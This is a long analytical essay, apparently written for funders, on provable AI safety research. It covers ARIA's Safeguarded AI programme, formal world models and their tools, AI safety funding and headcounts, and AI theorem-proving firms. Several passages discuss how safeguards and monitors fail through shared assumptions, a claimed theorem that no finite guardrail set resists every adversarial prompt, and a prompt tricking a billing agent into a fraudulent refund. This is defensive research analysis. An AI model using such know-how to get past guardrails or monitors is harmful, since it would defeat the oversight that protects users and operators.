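Safeguards can share a model of the world and still fail separately if one of them receives new information. The essay describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation. The soft rubber hitting the ball was the hardest part to simulate, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, without a proven limit on the error. A monitor that compared the real ball with the simulated one would depend on the same simulation as the robot, but it might catch the error by observing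 the real ball. However, if the simulation left out people and the sensors couldn't detect them, the monitor wouldn't notice somebody walking up to the table.

A company can test for shared failures by breaking one assumption at a time. For example, it could connect a harmless test machine to the internet without telling the monitoring team, then see whether any other safeguard detects the connection. If none does, the safeguards all depended on the machine being isolated, even if their designers believed otherwise.

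A funder should therefore estimate b, the benefit of a proof, from the whole set of safeguards. In the example with a shared assumption, suppose the loss would be 1,000 units if both safeguards failed. The expected loss is then about 53 units. Proving the second safeguard correct without changing what it depends on reduces the expected loss by about 3 units. Replacing that safeguard with a proved one that depends on something else reduces it by 48, but an unproved replacement that fails independently 10 per cent of the time would reduce it by 43. Most of the benefit comes from independence, so funders should pay for a proof when it is the cheapest way to get a safeguard with different weaknesses.

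### The NIST result on guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a theorem about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI from answering dangerous requests. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* reports that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, an input written to get past them. If this is right, nobody could prove that a fixed set of guardrails blocks every such prompt.

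Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the proof, which adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a form due to Gregory Chaitin. It has four steps:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. So for infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is true that no program that short outputs x.
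3. If a checker could verify this for some x, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and then output it.
4. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for its other instructions. For large n it is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output.

The contradiction shows that when n is large, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

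This establishes much less than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block a prompt. The x in the proof is one of the prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, which would be useless but would let no harmful request through. So the theorem can't imply that every set of guardrails has a gap. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of correct decisions exists in principle, although it would be far too long for anyone to write.

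The conclusion may well be true of useful guardrails for other reasons. Vassilev cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, and explains how ambiguous language helps attackers. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Nobody can write an exact rule that tells them apart by the wording alone, which is a problem of specification rather than logic.

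NIST passes on advice that makes sense whatever the theorem establishes. Organisations should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Proofs can contribute most to limiting the damage. If the billing agent can issue refunds, a clever prompt may well get it to issue a fraudulent one. The company can cap the agent's refunds at £500 a day, and engineers can prove that the access-rule engine enforces the cap for every possible sequence of requests. The engine decides based on the type of request, the account and the amount, so it doesn't have to interpret the prompt behind the request.

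## Formal world models as tools for science and engineering

Engineers can prove that an agent's refunds stay under a cap without modeling the outside world, but a grid operator deciding whether to switch off a line needs a world model to predict how the rest of the grid will respond. Dalrymple wanted world models mainly to support guarantees about AI, but an operator could also use one to check a plan that people made. The benefit is whatever a formal model adds to the simulators operators already have.

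### A tank with a bounded temperature

An ordinary simulation takes one set of inputs and predicts one outcome. A sound over-approximation is a range of outcomes that includes everything the system can do if the stated assumptions hold. It is called an over-approximation because it may also include outcomes that can never happen.

Take a hot-water tank at 50°C. Each hour it loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's, while its heater warms it. The engineer doesn't know the exact figures, but is sure that the room stays between 10 and 20 degrees and that the heater adds 3 to 4 degrees an hour. If the tank is at temperature T now, an hour later it must be between

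0.9T + 4 and 0.9T + 6

If the tank starts at 50 degrees, its temperature will be between 49 and 51 after one hour and between 45.3 and 54.7 after six. The range keeps widening but never goes above 60, because if T is at most 60, then 0.9T + 6 is at most 60 too. This proves that the tank can't reach 65 degrees however long the heater runs, although it doesn't predict the temperature at any particular time.

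Simulations of the same tank could mislead the engineer. If the engineer ran 1,000 day-long simulations, varying the room and the heater at random each hour, the tank would stay within about four degrees of 50 in nearly all of them. A hot week with a strong heater would take the tank much closer to 60, and the bound allows for that case.

The disadvantage is that the engineer will reject some safe plans. If the limit is 55 degrees, the engineer can approve running the heater for six hours but not seven, because the top of the range after seven hours is 55.2. Yet if the room is actually at 15 degrees and the heater adds 3.5, the tank will stay at 50 however long the heater runs. A thermometer helps, because each reading replaces the wide range with a narrow one.

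### Assumptions, parts and versions

The tank's bounds depend on assumptions that other people can check. Suppose the building manager lets the room fall to 5 degrees on winter nights. The lowest possible tank temperature then drops from 40 degrees to 35. If a process elsewhere in the plant needs water at 38 degrees or above, the tank no longer meets that requirement. Engineers can combine models of separate parts by checking that each part can work with everything the previous one can produce. If a replacement part meets the old one's guarantees, they only have to recheck its connections.

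Ordinary version control would probably miss this conflict, because the room's temperature and the process's requirement could be in different files. Ammann wants ARIA's software to merge changes to a model's structure instead of its text, and to identify any constraint that a merge would break.

Sometimes the probabilities themselves are uncertain. If good records show that a pump fails on 2 per cent of days, the chance of at least one failure in 30 days is about 45 per cent. With poor records, an engineer might be able to defend only a range of 1 to 3 per cent a day, which puts the 30-day chance anywhere from 26 to 60 per cent. Ammann wants the modelling language to handle both cases, so that a modeller doesn't have to invent a single number and present it as known.

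### ARIA's modelling language

Engineers have separate languages for physical change, control logic and random breakdowns. ARIA's theory teams are trying to define a common language for expressing and combining all three. ARIA expects a single dissertation-length definition of the language's grammar and meaning. The teams rely heavily on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine and translate into one another. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most business databases.

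The programme already has a working tool for a narrower language. Petrinaut is an open-source editor for Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when certain events happen. Ink & Switch, a research lab working on the programme, hosts a worked example about a supplier that refills a customer's nitrogen tank. In one version, the supplier sends a tanker each time the customer has drawn 8 units. But nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can run dry before the customer has drawn 8. The count then never reaches 8, and no tanker comes. Ordering when the tank falls to 15 units avoids the problem.

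Adding journey times to the model shows that when one tanker serves two sites, a busy customer can run out before it arrives. A busy customer with 16 units left has about 17 hours' supply, but the tanker may need 19 hours to get there: 9 to finish its other delivery, 4 to return and 6 to reach the customer. The supplier can simulate the model to estimate how often this happens, but simulation doesn't prove a limit on how often it can happen.

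The full version of this Petri net language also includes continuous change and random noise. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. A funder should therefore credit ARIA with the new software and any extensions, but not with the basic mathematics.

The programme's code repository lists designs for combining Petri nets and comparing their versions as still in progress. Designs for abstraction (replacing a detailed model with a simpler one) are only planned. These three features would most distinguish the tool from an ordinary simulator.

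### CatColab and epidemiology

With ARIA's support, the Topos Institute is developing CatColab, a web application for building formal models together. Version 0.6 came out in June 2026. According to *ACT for modeling*, the institute intends CatColab for the broader scientific community.

Epidemiologists often draw a disease as stocks of people, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, with flows between them. In 2023 John Baez, Xiaoyan Li and colleagues published a category-theoretic framework that lets software combine such diagrams. For example, a modeller could draw three stages of a disease in one diagram and four age groups in another, and the software would build the combined model with 12 stocks. If the modeller added a vaccinated stage to the first diagram, the software would build a model with 16 stocks, so the modeller wouldn't have to edit each age group by hand and risk forgetting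 one.

*ACT for Public Health* (Baez, 2025) also discusses causal loop diagrams, which record only whether one thing increases or decreases another. They can help a team agree on what affects what before anyone has data. But the use of these tools in public health is at an early stage. The American Institute of Mathematics' *Formal scientific modeling* describes a January 2026 workshop planned to consider how category theory "might advance insights into pandemic science". In engineering, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) explores how to connect CatColab to existing software for simulating several kinds of physics at once.

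Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame* demonstrates this in more detail with American flight records. The government publishes them as three tables, covering tickets, the journey in each direction, and individual flights. A modeller can require that a flight and the journey it belongs to always lead to the same ticket. An AI can suggest further rules, and a reliable checker tests each one against the data. Many, but not all, of the suggestions held.

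Ordinary databases can already enforce many such rules, but they make it harder to reorganise the data later, for instance by moving airport details into a separate table. The CatColab team wants users to state how the old structure relates to the new one, so that software can move the data. Ink & Switch does not compare this approach with ordinary database tools on the time it takes or the mistakes people make.

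### The early application projects

The clearest measured result is in energy. The SAGEflex project (February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*) set out to coordinate devices such as home batteries and heat pumps. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained a separate small neural network for each of 1,000 simulated devices in 15 minutes on one workstation. Over 31 test days, the devices cost about 12 per cent less to run than under a naive plan in which batteries stayed idle and generators always ran at full power.

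The networks reduced voltage problems without eliminating them. On one test day, the worst voltage was 3.62 percentage points beyond the permitted 5 per cent deviation when the networks were trained without the limits, and 0.95 points beyond it when they were trained with them. Including the limits raised the day's cost by 6 per cent, from $4,452 to $4,724. A gatekeeper with the voltage limit as its specification would have rejected both versions.

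SAGEflex also aimed to support ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs, GradMAP and a demonstration of data centres helping to stabilise the grid by varying the power their AI chips use. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* advertises a method of this second kind that slows computing by only 0.08 per cent. Both outputs could be useful to a grid operator, but PSAL Oxford does not describe either as a controller with a proof.

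GradMAP is good evidence for using a world model instead of ordinary machine learning alone. Its training used the grid's equations to calculate how each device's actions affected voltages. Standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without these equations, took up to ten times as long. With 1,000 devices, one of the two standard methods failed to learn effectively and the other needed too much computation to run. But the equations came from decades of conventional power engineering, and Zhou and colleagues wrote their software in JAX, a common machine learning tool. The result therefore doesn't show that modelling known physics requires a new language.

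In biopharmaceuticals, the published work is mostly preparation. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, the software company HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies in 2025. One proposed system would predict whether a refrigerated shipment is about to get too warm, then reroute or pause it. Its specification would forbid delivering any batch that had failed or still needed assessment. HASH cites an estimate that temperature failures cost the industry more than $35 billion a year, which is the size of the whole problem rather than a saving anyone has achieved.

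The interviews suggest that practical problems are often a bigger obstacle than mathematics. Companies keep data in separate systems, planners keep important rules in their heads, and suppliers may refuse to share information. Some planners repeat an AI's analysis by hand because they can't see how it reached its recommendation. HASH planned its pilots for 2026. Its co-lead on the project has since written on Ink & Switch's site that Petrinaut powers supply chain modelling in HASH's own platform, so the tool is in real use, though by a company that helped develop it.

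Work on transport and clinical trials has produced less. Ink & Switch's transport example simulates eight trucks at one depot and is meant to help an operator decide when to service them. ARIA named transport and healthcare in its original plans for applications, and gave clinical trials as one example of a possible use. It has since refocused its applications work, starting with cybersecurity.

### Learning the model instead of writing it

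The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes that AI should learn the world model. In 2025 he launched the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories according to how well the evidence supports them.

Suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well, but one puts the chance that a new mixture will explode at 1 per cent and the other at 21 per cent. Weighting them equally gives 11 per cent, though a cautious operator could use the higher figure. A scientist could also look for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. Comparing the theories in these ways would be useful even to people who never intended to put an AI in charge of the plant.

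A learned model could cover subjects that nobody has time to formalise, but its estimates are harder to trust than the tank's bounds. An engineer can check whether the room stays between 10 and 20 degrees. To trust the 11 per cent, the operator has to believe that the AI considered the right theories and weighed them properly. If the true theory is missing, both 11 and 21 per cent could be far too low. As a compromise, an AI could propose a model in a formal language, so that people can inspect its assumptions and a verifier can calculate what follows from them.

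### What to count as a benefit

A formal model is most likely to be worth building when the worst case matters more than the average, or when many teams keep changing parts of the same model. A planner who only wants cheaper deliveries may do just as well with a conventional simulator.

World models contributed 2.7 units to the illustrative grant, the product of q = 0.3, c = 0.6 and b = 15. If existing simulators already provide two-thirds of that benefit, b falls to 5 and the contribution to 0.9. A funder could get better evidence by paying a team to build a formal model of a system that already has a simulator, then counting the faults that only the formal model exposed. The comparison should include the time both teams spent, since preparation can be lengthy. HASH, for example, carried out more than 100 interviews before its pilots.

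The supporting software may have better prospects than the models. On its funding page, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the lab Ink & Switch wrote of the programme's goals that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", but it still expected to deliver useful open-source components. The lab already maintained Automerge, which keeps shared data consistent when several people edit it, so a funder should credit the grant only with the improvements it paid for.

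### Where the bounds stop helping

Human behaviour is difficult to bound because people react to forecasts. If hospitals hear that a model predicts a medicine shortage, they may stockpile the medicine and cause the shortage. A modeller could allow for orders of any size up to the hospitals' storage space, but then the model might be unable to rule out a shortage, whatever the plan. The nitrogen model avoids this problem by assuming that customers always consume at their contracted rate.

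In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in temperature doubles every two days. An initial error of 0.1 degrees could reach 12.8 degrees after two weeks, and a bound that wide is little more useful than knowing the season. Making the first measurement ten times as accurate would delay an error of that size by less than a week. Formal methods can calculate such bounds correctly, but they can't make them narrower than the system allows.

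A different problem is that a model can't account for a mechanism nobody knows about. A formal model of a clinical trial could show that the schedule never gives a patient two doses on the same day, but not that the drug has no unknown side effects.

Bounds can also become too wide when people combine models carelessly. If two of the hot-water tanks are in the same room and each stays between 40 and 60 degrees, a simple calculation allows them to differ by up to 20 degrees. But if they start at the same temperature, they can never differ by more than 10, because they share the room's temperature and only their heaters vary separately. A verifier has to track what the parts share to find the narrower bound, and this can take far more computation in a grid with thousands of connected devices.

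## Comparing funding with interpretability, oversight and governance

A funding decision depends only partly on what provable safety research could leave behind, because the same money could go to interpretability, scalable oversight or AI governance. To judge how neglected each field is, a funder needs to know how much money it already gets. None of these fields has an official total, so a funder has to assemble one from programme budgets, grant databases and estimates of how many people do the work.

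### What to count

Money per year works poorly as a measure of fields in which AI companies pay many of the researchers, though it suits comparisons between grants. Counts of full-time researchers include company staff, but the available counts are rough. Using both measures is useful because a mistake in one often makes the two disagree.

A field's funding total can vary severalfold depending on where a funder draws the field's boundary. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of grants and other events since 2005, records about $28 million for technical safety from the same funder in the same year. Open Philanthropy's own figure was about $50 million. All three figures could be right if they cover different sets of grants.

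A fair comparison of provable safety research with interpretability or governance counts only work funded to make AI safe. A funder needs a broader count, covering all formal methods, to estimate what share of secure software exists only because of AI safety funding, since an engineer at a cloud company can verify a library without having heard of AI safety.

Datasets of AI safety funding don't include the wide total. The only DARPA amount in *A genealogy of AI safety* is $10 million for GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which was mainly about defending machine learning systems against misleading inputs. HACMS, which did pay for proofs, is missing. The closest American public programme is the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at $20 million, of which $5 million overlaps with Open Philanthropy's grants. These figures can show that guaranteed safe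 AI is a small field, but not that secure software is short of money.

Grant records also leave out the safety staff of AI companies. The dataset's itemised interpretability grants total about $1 million, yet 100 to 200 people work on one branch of the field. At an illustrative $300,000 each, 150 people would cost $45 million a year. Companies employ many of these researchers, investors pay for others (the interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $50 million), and the dataset puts some grants in mixed categories. A funder can estimate the missing spending by multiplying each field's headcount by the same cost per person.

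### Turning budgets into yearly amounts

ARIA's £59 million covers the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. That is about £17 million a year, or $21 million at the rate of $1.25 to the pound used in *A genealogy of AI safety*.

ARIA is spending the money unevenly, with most of the £20 million for cybersecurity falling after September 2026. The other £39 million averages £11 million ($14 million) a year, which is probably a better estimate for 2025. A funder who regards the cybersecurity projects as ordinary security work should use this lower figure throughout.

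Counting a multi-year commitment as a single year's funding can make a field look several times better funded than it is. Canada has committed the equivalent of $36.5 million to its AI safety institute over five years, and Australia $19.7 million to its own over four. Both amounts count towards evaluations, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Together they add about $12 million a year to that field, but would add $56 million if the full amounts were counted in one year.

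One large grant can distort a donor's published annual total. Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant for OpenAI's general support.

The Alignment Project is harder to annualise because nobody knows whether it will be repeated. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads this fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced awards to 60 of more than 800 applicants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute promised another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Spread over 2025 and 2026, the £27 million comes to about £13.5 million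 a year, or $17 million.

Some of this money goes to research that seeks guarantees. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a project by Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto that uses game theory to seek provable limits on misbehaviour among groups of AI agents. It receives $165,000, presumably Canadian, for a year. Another award went to LawZero for Scientist AI, which Bengio hopes will be safe by design. Counting both as provable safety research would barely change the comparison with ARIA, because the maximum grant is £1 million.

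### What private funders pay for

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is by far the largest donor, with about $400 million in published AI safety grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors, directed more than $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed about $35 million, Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million and Schmidt Sciences about $10 million. With several smaller funders, the total is around $550 million. ARIA's $21 million a year equals about 4 per cent of that.

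Private funding may more than triple in 2026. Estimates for the year are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic. Smaller funders bring the total to almost $1.8 billion. ARIA's yearly budget would then be little more than 1 per cent of the private total, so provable safety research could become relatively more neglected even if its own funding did not fall.

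These estimates are probably too high. The one for Longview doubles the amount it moved in the first half of the year, and the one for the OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Donors also don't always deliver the money they promise. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022, but *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only $18.7 million in named grants before the fund collapsed that November.

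Little of the private money seems to go to research on provable safety. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, and neither formal verification nor guaranteed safe AI is among them. Seven of the areas aim to make a model's internals or reasoning easier to inspect. Another five cover attacks on models and defences against them, including tests of oversight methods such as debate.

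The closest match is a pair of areas under the heading "Trust from first principles". Open Philanthropy points out there that people trust nuclear power plants because of validated theories instead of trial and error, a comparison ARIA has also used. But it wanted different work. In one of the two areas, researchers would use a model's internal activity to estimate the chance of a harmful output too rare to find by random sampling, whereas a verifier in a guaranteed safe AI system has to produce a bound. Researchers could also have submitted a proposal built on proofs as a new "moonshot" for aligning superintelligence, an area for which the funder set a high bar.

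Open Philanthropy's list is better evidence of where money will go than of which research deserves it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged favouring areas its grant evaluators knew well, though it expected to fund some proposals outside those areas. A specialist in formal methods could therefore have applied, but at a disadvantage.

The best yearly figure for governance grants is an old one, from 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $18.4 million for governance that year and $24.6 million for technical safety. Governance had received $0.4 million in 2018. Governments have since taken on much of the governance work themselves. UK AISI alone has about £50 million a year, though it spends much of that on technical research and testing.

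### Counting the researchers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work full time in each of dozens of research areas. Its range for guaranteed safe AI is 10 to 100 people. The range is 100 to 200 for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into recognisable concepts.

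Adding up 13 of the review's interpretability entries gives 380 to 930 people, but this total counts many people more than once. The review lists Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, under five of the 13. Organisations devoted to technical AI safety employed only about 620 people in 2025, so the upper total would require hundreds of interpretability researchers elsewhere. The largest single entry, 100 to 200 people, is a safer minimum for the field.

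Scalable oversight seems to have no more people working on it than guaranteed safe AI, though the ranges are too wide to be sure. The review estimates that 2 to 20 people work on training strong models with weaker supervisors and 1 to 10 on using AI to supervise the improvement of other AI. It gives no figure for debate. Another 10 to 100 work on monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, for a total of 13 to 130. This monitoring is arguably closer to surveillance than to supervision, and without it the total is 3 to 30.

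It is just as unclear which work counts as provable safety research. The review separately counts 5 to 10 researchers who try to prove that a safety method would work with unlimited time and data. Adding them, along with Scientist AI and attempts to explain networks formally (1 to 10 each), raises the range to 17 to 130 people. This total also counts some people twice, since Dalrymple appears under both guaranteed safe AI and the unlimited-resources work.

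All these numbers are rough. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from the research company AE Studio found that the entry on the company's work listed three papers under nonexistent titles. The compilers corrected the titles, but headcounts are harder for readers to check, so similar errors in them could easily remain.

The review does not cover policy. In 2025 about 490 people worked at 45 organisations concerned with AI governance, policy, forecasting or advocacy, and about 220 of them were at organisations that mainly do governance. Both counts are probably too broad for a comparison with work on catastrophic risk. For example, they include 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where perhaps a quarter of the work is about the most advanced AI. But they leave out academics who work on governance elsewhere.

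### The figures side by side

| Subject | Figure | Period | Source | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $21m a year | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | *A genealogy of AI safety*, annualised | Sound total, uneven spending |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10 to 100 people | 2025 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Rough |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m in total | Whole programme | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Includes work other than proof |
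| Interpretability grants | $1m in total | 2005 to mid-2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Poor, omits company staff |
| Interpretability | At least 100 to 200 people | 2025 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Rough, one branch only |
| Scalable oversight | 13 to 130 people | 2025 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, summed | Rough, omits debate |
| Governance grants | $18.4m | 2023 | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Old and incomplete |
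| Governance, policy and advocacy | About 490 people | 2025 | Organisations' websites | Fair, but too broad |
| Alignment Project | $17m a year | 2025 and 2026 | UK AISI, annualised | Sound total, many fields |
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 2025 | Its published grants | Fair, omits private grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m | 2025 | A staff member's post | One statement |
| SFF | $35m | 2025 | *A genealogy of AI safety* | Good, though not all for AI |
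| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2025 | *A genealogy of AI safety* | One programme |

Estimates by headcount and by dollars agree reasonably well for guaranteed safe AI. At the illustrative $300,000 per person a year, 10 to 100 people would cost $3 million to $30 million. ARIA's $21 million is within that range and would pay for 70 people if all of it went to researchers. The same method gives $30 million to $60 million for interpretability and about $150 million for governance.

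These totals give a first estimate of neglectedness in Cotton-Barratt's sense. Another $1 million a year would add almost 5 per cent to ARIA's budget, about 2 per cent to interpretability's $45 million, and 0.7 per cent to governance funding. On neglectedness alone, guaranteed safe AI scores about twice as high as interpretability and about seven times as high as governance. The lead over interpretability is small and would disappear if guaranteed safe AI were half as tractable as interpretability.

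### Grants that cross boundaries

The nonprofit FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money will pay for technical research, a new governance team, fellowships and events. The research includes work on robustness, deception and formal safety cases. FAR.AI doesn't publish how much goes to each field, so any split would be a guess, and counting the whole sum toward one field would overstate that field's funding.

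Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences are among FAR.AI's supporters, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to their funding would count some of the same dollars twice. The Alignment Project creates the same problem, because ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both contribute to it. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists the project's full £27 million under UK AISI, although £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and flags the overlap in its data. Adding up the table's rows therefore wouldn't give a real total. To get one, a funder would have to count only what donors paid or only what researchers received.

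SFF's row also includes money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that the fund recommended that year and finds that about 86 per cent of the money, or about $30 million, went to AI.

Unpublished grants matter most for the smallest fields. Coefficient Giving gave away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and its public database doesn't show how much went to AI safety through unpublished grants. An unpublished $5 million grant would be less than 1 per cent of that year's private AI safety funding. If it went to guaranteed safe AI, it would equal nearly a quarter of ARIA's yearly budget, and the field would be noticeably less neglected than it looks.

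### Dependence on one programme

Interpretability and governance have many funders, but most of the known funding for guaranteed safe AI comes from a single public programme that runs until the end of 2027. Shallow Review also lists Manifund, Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Canadian research bodies Mila and CIFAR as funders, without amounts. A decision in London about that one programme can therefore change the field's size by more than all the other donors combined.

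A foundation planning a grant for 2027 to 2029 should compare it with the funding the field will have in those years. If ARIA spends at its average rate, it would provide $21 million in 2027 and nothing in 2028 or 2029, an average of $7 million a year. An extra $1 million a year would add 14 per cent to that, compared with 5 per cent if ARIA provided $21 million every year, so the field would look three times as neglected.

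However, the grant might not achieve three times as much. The foundation's researchers could lose their collaborators and the engineers who maintain ARIA's toolkit, and the grant might have to pay for both. Before committing, the foundation should ask ARIA's teams which of them have funding after 2027, and ask the other funders whether they intend to replace any funding that ends.

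## Whether the work is neglected when companies fund AI theorem proving

Counts of AI safety funding leave out companies that build AI theorem provers for profit. These provers search for proofs, which a proof assistant such as Lean then checks. Dalrymple's gatekeeper needs such a system, so a funder could reasonably object that investors are already paying for an essential part of provable safety research.

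### Start-ups and large companies

Four start-ups have raised at least $528 million between them, about seven times the budget of ARIA's whole programme.

| Company | Money raised | What it sells or plans to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295m in three rounds | Mathematical reasoning, software and chip verification |
| Axiom | $200m | Proofs in mathematics and checks on AI-written code |
| Pramaana Labs | $27m | Checks on AI answers in regulated work |
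| Theorem | $6m | Software verification |

Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024 and $100 million the following July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its latest round was $120 million in November 2025, at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Axiom is valued at $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). The amounts for the two smaller companies, Pramaana Labs and Theorem, come from SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*.

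Some of this money will go to things a safety funder wouldn't recognise as safety work, since it also has to cover sales, research in pure mathematics and several years of computing. But the total omits the large AI companies, which don't publish what they spend on theorem proving. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* that the company has been investing in automated reasoning for security since 2014.

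Companies' provers are good enough to compete with anything a research grant could build. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's 11-day proof, which included 29,500 intermediate theorems, overtook a community project that Kevin Buzzard had launched in 2024. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, can now verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, and customers pay by usage. The American fusion laboratory DIII-D says that Aristotle rebuilt some of the laboratory's reactor control software within four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt.

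A foundation that pays for another general-purpose prover is therefore unlikely to change much. ARIA reached a similar conclusion when it cancelled its machine learning grant. But a safety guarantee requires more than a prover, and investors are not paying for everything it requires.

### Who pays for each task

Lean, the software that checks the proofs, depends largely on donations. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit founded in 2023, develops it with money from the financier Alex Gerko and several foundations. In July 2025 Gerko gave $5 million to Lean FRO and another $5 million to start the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics. Harmonic made its first donation in February 2026.

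That July, Amazon announced the largest single donation in the history of the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit. Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* gives no amount, but it was presumably more than Gerko's $5 million. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, is both an Amazon vice-president and the non-profit's chief architect, so the project relies on Amazon for more than money. The checkers are in fairly good condition, and de Moura told Lorica that a third verified checker was coming soon.

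Libraries are growing quickly because AI can write them, but people still have to check the definitions. On Xena, Buzzard describes Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of every finite group. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right.

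A successful proof doesn't give the same reassurance about a safety specification. Mathematicians already believed the classification theorem, and a wrong definition would probably have made the formal statement false and impossible to prove. But it's easier to prove that a system meets a safety specification when the specification omits a danger, so the proof may succeed despite the omission.

Companies have much less reason to pay for world models than for provers. The main funder of work on world models is ARIA, whose programme ends in 2027. Amazon supports a little related work through academic grants. University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* (2026) lists a project at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, on formalising scientific computing in Lean.

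Public money also pays for tools that help people write and review specifications, such as ARIA's toolkit. According to Cryspen's *EIC Transition* (2026), the company is using a European Innovation Council grant to build another, a specification and verification toolkit called Spectrum. Cryspen intends to sell a product, so its best tools may serve customers who already have money for verification.

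Software with no paying owner has attracted more interest than an economist might predict. The maintainers of the 123 libraries in the October study did not have to hire Anthropic or Theorem to verify them. Amazon also gave one of its academic awards to Ronghui Gu at Columbia University for work on proving security properties of existing system software without modifying it.

Maintenance has not kept up with this support. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* says the company regards maintainers as a major bottleneck, even though it sends them detailed reports. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through the reports, but someone still has to change the code, test it and release a new version.

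The last column of this table is a judgement based on that evidence, and it could change within months.

| Task | Who pays now | Evidence | Neglected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Investors and AI companies | Four start-ups raised $528m | No |
| Proof checkers | Donors, Amazon and Harmonic | Lean FRO's list of supporters; two verified checkers | Not now, but dependent on a few donors |
| Libraries | Donors and AI companies | $5m for the Mathlib Initiative; Axiom's AI-written definitions | Writing no, human checking yes |
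| Specifications of safety | Companies, for their own products | Pramaana's rules for regulated work; Amazon's policies for AI agents | Yes, where outsiders would suffer the harm |
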